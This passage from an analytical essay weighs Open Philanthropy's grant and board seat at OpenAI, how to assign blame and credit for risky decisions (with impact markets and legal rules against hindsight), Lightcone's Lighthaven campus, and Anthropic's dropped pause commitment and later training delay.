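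Moskovitz thought this was a bad analogy, because investors will pay for a good story and smaller successes along the way. He also noted that OpenAI's original backers had promised up to $1 billion. That promise seems to have been worth much less than $1 billion. KTVU describes Musk as the nonprofit's main early funder and puts his contribution at $38 million, and he left less than a year after the grant. The founders' plans for a for-profit subsidiary support Moskovitz's account better, since they show that OpenAI had another way to raise money and was already considering it.

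The grant may have mattered more as a signal than as money. Several people in these discussions thought that the work of effective altruists who took jobs at OpenAI was worth far more to the company than $30 million. One defender of the grant guessed that people with such motives had brought advanced AI forward by six months to three years, but doubted that most of them worked there because of the grant. If the grant caused 5% of that speed-up, it brought advanced AI forward by 9 to 55 days. The 5% is only an illustration, but it shows why an argument about OpenAI's finances alone can't settle how much the grant sped up AI development.

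The claim that OpenAI would have existed without the grant is therefore well supported. It is still unclear whether the grant sped up AI or slowed it down.

### What the seat changed

Moskovitz described Karnofsky's role as making room for concerns about safety and governance and encouraging OpenAI's leaders to spend time on them. He gave no example of a decision that this had changed. He was unsure what he could legally share, and said that a director's influence is hard to demonstrate in any case. Open Philanthropy had planned to ask whether the partnership had led to "concrete differences in OpenAI's activities", with a more thorough review after three years. That review, if it took place, and the minutes of the board's meetings would be the best evidence. Without them, outsiders cannot tell whether Karnofsky's time on the board did much good.

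The grant's link to the events of November 2023 is indirect. A participant in the 2024 discussion quoted a writer's speculation that Karnofsky had endorsed Toner as his replacement. If he had, the grant may have been necessary for Altman's dismissal, which needed the votes of four of the six directors and received exactly four. If there was a 50% chance that Toner would not have been on the board without the grant, and a 50% chance that someone else in her seat would have voted against the dismissal, then there was a 25% chance that Altman would have kept his job throughout without the grant.

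That possibility doesn't clearly count in the grant's favour. The dismissal failed, and the board lost its most safety-minded members as a result. On 18 November, the day after the dismissal, one commenter still thought the grant was a good bet but feared that Altman would return and remove those directors. Someone who thinks the attempt left OpenAI less careful should count some of that damage against the grant.

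### Whether losing the seat was a separate mistake

People who defend the grant but regret the loss of the seat are judging two decisions. Any estimate of the grant's expected value in 2017 had to allow for the chance that the seat would not last. On the podcast, Karnofsky described it as a seat "for a few years", so Open Philanthropy may never have expected to keep it. A short stay weakens part of the original case. If transformative AI was equally likely to arrive in any of the next 20 years, a director who served for three of them would have a 15% chance of being on the board when it arrived.

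Open Philanthropy could answer that a young organisation's early choices last. The capped-profit structure of 2019, for example, left the nonprofit's board with the legal power to dismiss Altman four years later. But it also gave OpenAI's employees and investors a large financial interest in the company, and they brought him back. Karnofsky was a director when OpenAI adopted this structure. His part in the decision is not public, though it may be the most important thing to know about his time on the board.

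The way Karnofsky lost the seat can also be traced to 2017. Nobody could have foreseen that his fiancée would help to found a competitor, but Open Philanthropy knew that its only director at OpenAI had close personal ties to the laboratory's staff, and that such ties can force a director to resign. It could have asked for the right to name his successor. If it never asked, the agreement had an avoidable weakness. If OpenAI refused, the seat was worth less than it appeared, and Open Philanthropy should have taken this into account before making the grant.

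OpenAI has since appointed Christiano without a grant like the one in 2017. This is weak evidence that it might have appointed safety-minded directors even without that grant, though it was under far more public pressure in 2026 than in 2017.

### Where the danger of AI comes in

People can decide without a view about AI risk whether Open Philanthropy handled its conflicts of interest well, whether OpenAI would have started without the money and whether Karnofsky changed any votes. But they need one to estimate the grant's expected effect on the risk of catastrophe, as with the imaginary research centre.

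Suppose that the grant brought advanced AI forward by three days, and that an extra year of preparation would lower the risk of catastrophe by two percentage points. Losing three days would then add about 0.016 points to the risk (3/365 × 2). Suppose also that the board seat had a 2% chance of making OpenAI act more carefully at an important moment. That extra care would lower the risk by one point if careful developers can make AI safe, but by only 0.1 points if only a worldwide halt would work.

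| Effect on risk, in percentage points | Careful developers can make AI safe | Only a halt would work |
|---|---|---|
| Three days of lost preparation | +0.016 | +0.016 |
| Board seat | −0.020 | −0.002 |
| Total | −0.004 | +0.014 |

On these invented figures, anyone who thinks there is more than about a 20% chance that only a halt would work should conclude that the grant did harm on average. Deciding that preparation and careful behaviour both matter twice as much would double every figure in the table but wouldn't change the sign of any total. But if the grant sped AI up by four days instead of three, it did harm in both columns, and if Moskovitz is right that it slowed AI down, it did good in both.

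The people closest to the grant have not all drawn the same conclusion from their greater worry about AI risk. Christiano wrote that the danger had become acute and gave this as a reason to join OpenAI's board. Someone who believes insiders cannot steer AI companies could accept his 15% estimate and still think Open Philanthropy should not have made the grant.

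## Blame, credit and the next decision

Suppose the critics are right that Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI made a catastrophe more likely. Karnofsky and his colleagues might still deserve no blame if the bet was reasonable at the time. The verdict also would not settle what their successors should fund next, since nobody can take the money back and that choice depends on the options open now.

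### Whether bad decisions should cost people their influence

Fowler argued against the grant partly on the premise that people who face no repercussions for terrible decisions have nothing at stake when they make them. Grantmakers spend other people's money, and an AI catastrophe would hurt everyone, so a funder's staff bear only a tiny share of the harm from a bad grant. The prospect of losing their influence would give them a personal reason to be careful. Replacing them might also put people with better judgment in charge, although one bad result is weak evidence of who has better judgment.

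Another participant in the 2024 discussion called this scapegoating and recommended blameless reviews, a practice that began in medicine and aviation. Google's engineers write up serious failures on the assumption that everyone involved meant well and acted sensibly on the information they had. They then try to find and fix whatever left people with poor information. Staff who expect punishment hide problems, so faults last longer. Google credits the practice with fewer outages, but this is its own assessment.

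The people who made the OpenAI grant have much of the evidence about it, and they will probably share more with a reviewer who has not already decided to remove them. The participant added that a reviewer who wrongly assumes a moral failing may never discover the mistake. If leaders in a field as treacherous as AI were dismissed after every error, inexperienced people would always be in charge.

A reader who sided with Fowler replied that nobody had alleged a moral failing. Someone can be a good researcher and still negotiate badly with venture capitalists, and their friends can say so without condemning them. The reader also worried that a norm against blame would stop people from sharing accurate information about who decides well.

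The same reader asked who Karnofsky and Christiano were accountable to. A manager who runs a blameless review can order staff to hand over records and change their duties afterwards. Outsiders have no such power over a large funder, and many of the people who know enough to criticise it depend on its grants. If the funder can decline a blameless review, the review may never happen. The first participant accepted that this changed things and said a demand for an investigation or an apology would have been easier to support.

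American aviation handles the conflict by separating the two tasks. The National Transportation Safety Board investigates why aircraft crash without assigning legal fault, and Congress bars people who sue for damages from using the board's accident reports as evidence. A different agency can still suspend a pilot's licence. A funder could similarly give an independent investigator full access to the records of a disputed grant and leave decisions about jobs to someone else. The investigator would need an income that did not come from the funder.

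### Crediting success and excusing failure

Repercussions can also encourage recklessness if people apply them unevenly. Suppose a project has a 60% chance of doing 10 units of good and a 40% chance of doing 50 units of harm. Its expected value is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 50 = −14, so nobody should start it. Suppose also that the person deciding cares only about their reputation, which depends on how others judge the decision.

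| How others judge the decision | After success | After failure | Average effect on reputation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always by expected value | −14 | −14 | −14 |
| Always by outcome | +10 | −50 | −14 |
| Success by outcome, failure by expected value | +10 | −14 | +0.4 |
| Success by outcome, failure excused completely | +10 | 0 | +6 |

Always judging projects by expected value discourages bad bets as much as always judging them by outcome. Judging successes by outcome and failures by expected value encourages bad bets, even when critics correctly identify the failures as bad bets. Anyone who defends a failure as reasonable at the time should therefore be just as ready to call a success lucky. Outcome bias makes this hard, because people already give too much credit for good results.

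One effective altruist defended publicly praising and shaming people based on results, because nobody can calculate the expected value of every decision a person has made, while results are visible and on average track expected value. The same person conceded that this makes some people ashamed of having taken sensible risks.

This defence fails for the largest risks, because no penalty can take more from people than they have. If a ruined reputation is a loss of only 10 units for the decider, judging by outcome gives them an average payoff of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = +2, and the project looks attractive again. After human extinction there would be no penalty at all, so somebody has to stop such gambles before they start.

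Judging by outcome can also make people too cautious. A project with a 10% chance of doing 100 units of good and a 90% chance of wasting one unit has an expected value of 9.1 units. But nine times out of ten it will fail, and its backers will have to explain why. People who fear blame more than they enjoy praise may turn it down.

### Paying for impact afterwards

Some effective altruists want to reward good results through retroactive funding, in which a funder pays for a project after it has succeeded. *Impact Markets*, an essay on how to design such schemes, starts with the simplest version, in which a funder announces that it may later pay people who do things it likes. One team has done this for good posts on the Effective Altruism Forum. Such a scheme amounts to a prize, and it does not help anyone who needs money to begin.

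Impact certificates are meant to solve that problem. A project's founders sell investors a certificate that represents its impact and use the money to do the work. If the project goes well, a charitable funder buys the certificate from the investors, who make a profit. The investors take the risk and search for promising projects, much as venture capitalists do, while the funder has the easier job of judging finished work. One estimate of the gain in efficiency over ordinary grants ranged from 60 to 11,000 times, which is too wide a range to rely on.

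The main objection is that a certificate's price can't fall below zero. In the gamble above, a funder might pay 10 for the certificate after a success and nothing after a disaster. Investors would then treat a disaster the same as no effect and value the certificate at 6 in advance, although the project does 14 units of harm on average.

Careful funders can do little about this. According to *Impact markets may incentivize predictably net-negative projects*, the price depends on the most that any future funder will pay, so one imprudent buyer is enough to raise it. Ordinary grantmaking has a similar weakness, because a bad project needs only one enthusiastic funder. But in a market, investors can also profit if a bad project happens to turn out well. One critic of impact markets imagined certificates for OpenAI. They could be worth $100 million if investors saw a 10% chance that somebody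 would later pay $1 billion for them, even if everyone now thought founding the company was a mistake.

A proposed fix is to cap the payment at the project's expected value when it began. The gamble would then earn nothing even if it succeeded, because its expected value was negative. A project with an expected value of 5 that achieved 100 by luck would earn at most 5.

The cap works only if funders estimate the original expected value correctly. If they estimate it after a success, hindsight bias will tend to make the figure too high, so somebody should record an estimate before the work begins. Investors can also bet on a funder's mistakes. If ten funders each have an independent 2% chance of wrongly approving a harmful project, there is an 18% chance that at least one will. The cap also removes much of the scheme's appeal, because the funder again has to do the difficult forecasting that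 certificates were supposed to leave to investors.

It seems safer to keep projects that could do severe harm out of the market. One grants programme that lets investors back its proposals screens out such projects in advance. Its organiser understood that AI safety and building the effective altruism community were especially dangerous areas for such a market.

### Two legal rules against hindsight

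Courts have to judge decisions after learning how they turned out, and American law has rules that limit the effect of hindsight. One is the business judgment rule in Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated. When shareholders sue directors over a decision that lost money, the court presumes that the directors informed themselves, acted in good faith and honestly believed that they were serving the company. The shareholders have to disprove this, for example by showing a conflict of interest or gross negligence in gathering information. If they can't, the court will not ask whether the decision was wise, provided it had some rational business purpose. In 2009 a Delaware court used the rule to dismiss claims that Citigroup's directors had ignored warning signs and should pay for the company's losses on risky mortgages.

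The rule protects directors' willingness to take risks. William Allen, then head of Delaware's business court, explained in a 1996 case that directors usually own a small part of the company, so they gain little when a risky project succeeds. If they had to repay the whole loss when one failed, they would refuse risks that shareholders would want them to take, since shareholders can spread their money over many companies.

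The drawback is that directors who follow a proper procedure can make a foolish decision without consequences, which may encourage them to collect reports for show. But the rule can also make directors liable for a decision that seems to have turned out well. In 1985 Delaware's highest court held the directors of Trans Union liable for approving the company's sale after a two-hour meeting, without reading the agreement, even though the price was far above the market value of the shares. The following year Delaware allowed companies to exempt their directors from paying damages for carelessness.

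A reviewer who applied the same approach to the OpenAI grant would examine Open Philanthropy's conflicts of interest and what it did to inform itself, but would not judge the bet itself. That seems too lenient for decisions that endanger the public. Unlike shareholders, people who might die in an AI catastrophe can neither choose whether to take the risk nor spread it.

Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence deals with changes that people make after an accident. If a customer falls down a shop's stairs and the owner then installs a handrail, the customer can't use the handrail in court to prove that the owner was negligent. The rule's drafters gave two reasons. The first is that a careful owner might also add a handrail after an accident that was nobody's fault, so the change is weak evidence of negligence. On this point they quoted an English judge who in 1869 rejected the idea that "because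 the world gets wiser as it gets older, therefore it was foolish before". The second reason, which they gave more weight, is that owners might put off repairs if a repair could lose them a lawsuit.

Rule 407 sometimes keeps useful evidence from a jury, since a quick and cheap repair may suggest that the owner could easily have acted sooner. A court can still admit evidence of the repair for other purposes, such as showing that a handrail was feasible if the owner denies it. The rule may also do little to encourage repairs, because an owner who leaves the stairs dangerous already risks a second accident and a second lawsuit. It also protects repairs more reliably than the investigations that lead to them. Many federal courts have admitted companies' internal accident reports, so a company that investigates itself candidly may be producing evidence against itself.

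### Continuing after a decision one regrets

People who made a harmful decision can still have good reason to continue with it. Suppose that founding an AI company raised the risk of catastrophe by one percentage point, and that closing it now would send its staff and customers to less careful rivals, raising the risk by another half a point. The founders should regret starting the company but keep it open. Conversely, a grant may have done a lot of good, but renewing it would achieve nothing if the researchers have already answered their question.

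Lightcone continued to provide space but changed its approach. After a year or two of running the Berkeley office, it bought a hotel for $16.5 million and spent about $6 million on renovations, according to *(The) Lightcone is nothing without its people*, its December 2024 appeal for donations. The same money would have paid for the old office for about 16 years. The hotel became Lighthaven, a campus of seven buildings for conferences, fellowships and visiting researchers.

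Lightcone first offered the campus for hire in *The Lighthaven campus is open for bookings*, usually at $100 to $250 per person per day, with discounts for projects it thought good for the world. It later explained that charging makes relations with guests less sycophantic, and that it prefers to charge even though this prevents some arrangements that would do good. It also holds large events with people from neighbouring communities, which it thinks makes the venue less insular. When the office closed, Pace had said he would prefer something similar, an ongoing festival of events and workshops, perhaps with a small office for independent researchers.

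These changes address the founders' complaints about flattery and about committing to a large, fixed group of people. They do less to address the worry that Lightcone was helping AI companies. One critic objected that Lighthaven hosted an event where Sam Altman spoke.

By December 2024 Lightcone had about $200,000 in the bank and wanted about $3 million for the following year, to run Lighthaven and LessWrong. A donor could compare what another $3 million would achieve with other uses of the money and with selling the property, without first judging whether buying the hotel had been wise.

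Habryka told donors he thought that no organisation had done more per dollar than Lightcone to reduce the danger from AI in the previous five years, a period that includes the office. He also wrote that the wider community's good and bad effects were similar in size, that it was unclear which were larger, and that Lightcone had substantially reduced the bad ones. The two claims are compatible, but an organisation that needs money has a motive to judge itself kindly. Donors would have learned more from an outside review of what each venue had changed.

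### Anthropic's dropped promise

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy set levels of AI capability and the safeguards each would require. If a model could help people make biological weapons, for example, Anthropic would have to protect it better against misuse and theft. The company committed to pausing if it could not have the safeguards ready in time, as Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. In February 2026 it dropped that commitment. It turned some of the more demanding safeguards into recommendations for the whole industry, and promised to publish regular risk reports and a list of non-binding safety goals.

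An organisation that drops a promise isn't necessarily admitting that making it was a mistake. As with the handrail, a sensible organisation may change course because it has learned something. The reasons that people at Anthropic gave are better evidence of what they were admitting, which varies from one reason to another.

Anthropic (2026) described a mixed record. The policy had pushed it to build filters against requests for help with chemical and biological weapons, and it had put the stricter safeguards into effect in May 2025. OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar policies within months, and California, New York and the European Union had begun to require such documents. But the capability levels proved ambiguous. Anthropic's models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests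 were not enough to show that the risk was high. Governments had also done less than Anthropic hoped, and it thought a single company might be unable to provide the safeguards needed at the highest levels.

On that account, the promise did some good but rested partly on a political forecast that proved wrong. Sam Bowman, who works at Anthropic, likewise said the company had misjudged what the environment would be like by 2026. The decision could still have been reasonable in 2023, even though the forecast was wrong.

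Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea in 2023 and later led the revision, conceded more, writing that he did not think unilateral commitments to pause had ever been a good idea and that he wished the original policy had not given such a strong impression of making them. This criticism of the design would apply even if governments had acted. He also thought the old policy had distorted Anthropic's risk assessments. If staff declared that a model had reached a dangerous level, the company would face enormous costs or a pause, so they had a reason to conclude that it had not. Reviews that punish people for admitting mistakes distort assessments in the same way.

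In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Habryka as saying that the old policy was obviously unworkable and that Anthropic should never have published it. Habryka thought the company was right to abandon the policy but should still answer for breaking a promise.

People disagree about whether the policy was a promise. It allowed Anthropic to revise it and, from the second version, to lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to reach the same level of capability without equivalent ones. But Habryka reported that employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, once told a critic that the conditions for a pause were very clear and that the critic could not have read the policy. After the revision, Hubinger said he had only described where the lines were and had not promised that they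 would never move. Williams and Freund conclude that Anthropic gave many people the impression that the policy was a binding commitment and failed to correct it.

That impression probably won Anthropic trust and recruits. A company that gains credit for making a promise and loses none for breaking it has a reason to promise too much, much as the gambler in the table has a reason to gamble. Mowshowitz therefore thinks Anthropic should face a penalty even if it was right to drop the promise. But he also gives it credit for announcing the change in advance. If critics punished the announcement, other companies would learn to break their promises quietly. A better penalty is to trust Anthropic's next promises less, because that penalises the company for overstating its commitment without discouraging it from being open about changes.

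What Anthropic should have done in 2026 is a separate question. Williams and Freund consider three options. The first was to keep the promise and pause when necessary, which in Anthropic's view would have meant falling behind less responsible developers. The second was to keep the promise and use the escape clause, which would have tempted Anthropic to argue that its own models added little risk. The third, which they prefer, was to drop the promise, explain why and offer more transparency. They still think the change makes it more likely that Anthropic will release a model with unacceptable risks. They also fear that other companies will weaken their policies without becoming more open.

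In November 2026 Anthropic voluntarily did some of what it had stopped promising to do. It moved the start of training for its next model from November to January and held back the general release of new advanced models, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Dario Amodei said no security incident had prompted the training delay. He called six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, as Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*.

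A critic argued in *Same Song, New Ticker* that nobody outside Anthropic had seen the original date, and that the company alone decides when its safety work is good enough to resume. The critic still believed Anthropic had delayed something, because it had told investors so in an October prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk. The delay is therefore some evidence that Anthropic will make sacrifices for safety without having promised to, but it gives outsiders nothing to hold the company to next time.

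Amodei (2026) announced the delay in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, where he wrote that Anthropic had surely made many mistakes but that its record validated its overall strategy. Other companies did copy some of Anthropic's practices, but the record can't show whether the benefit of this outweighed the harm from Anthropic speeding up the race, which Amodei acknowledges. In April, Mowshowitz had set a narrower test, promising to admit publicly that he was wrong if Anthropic ever made an important sacrifice by pausing for an extended period. The six-week delay is probably too short to meet that condition.
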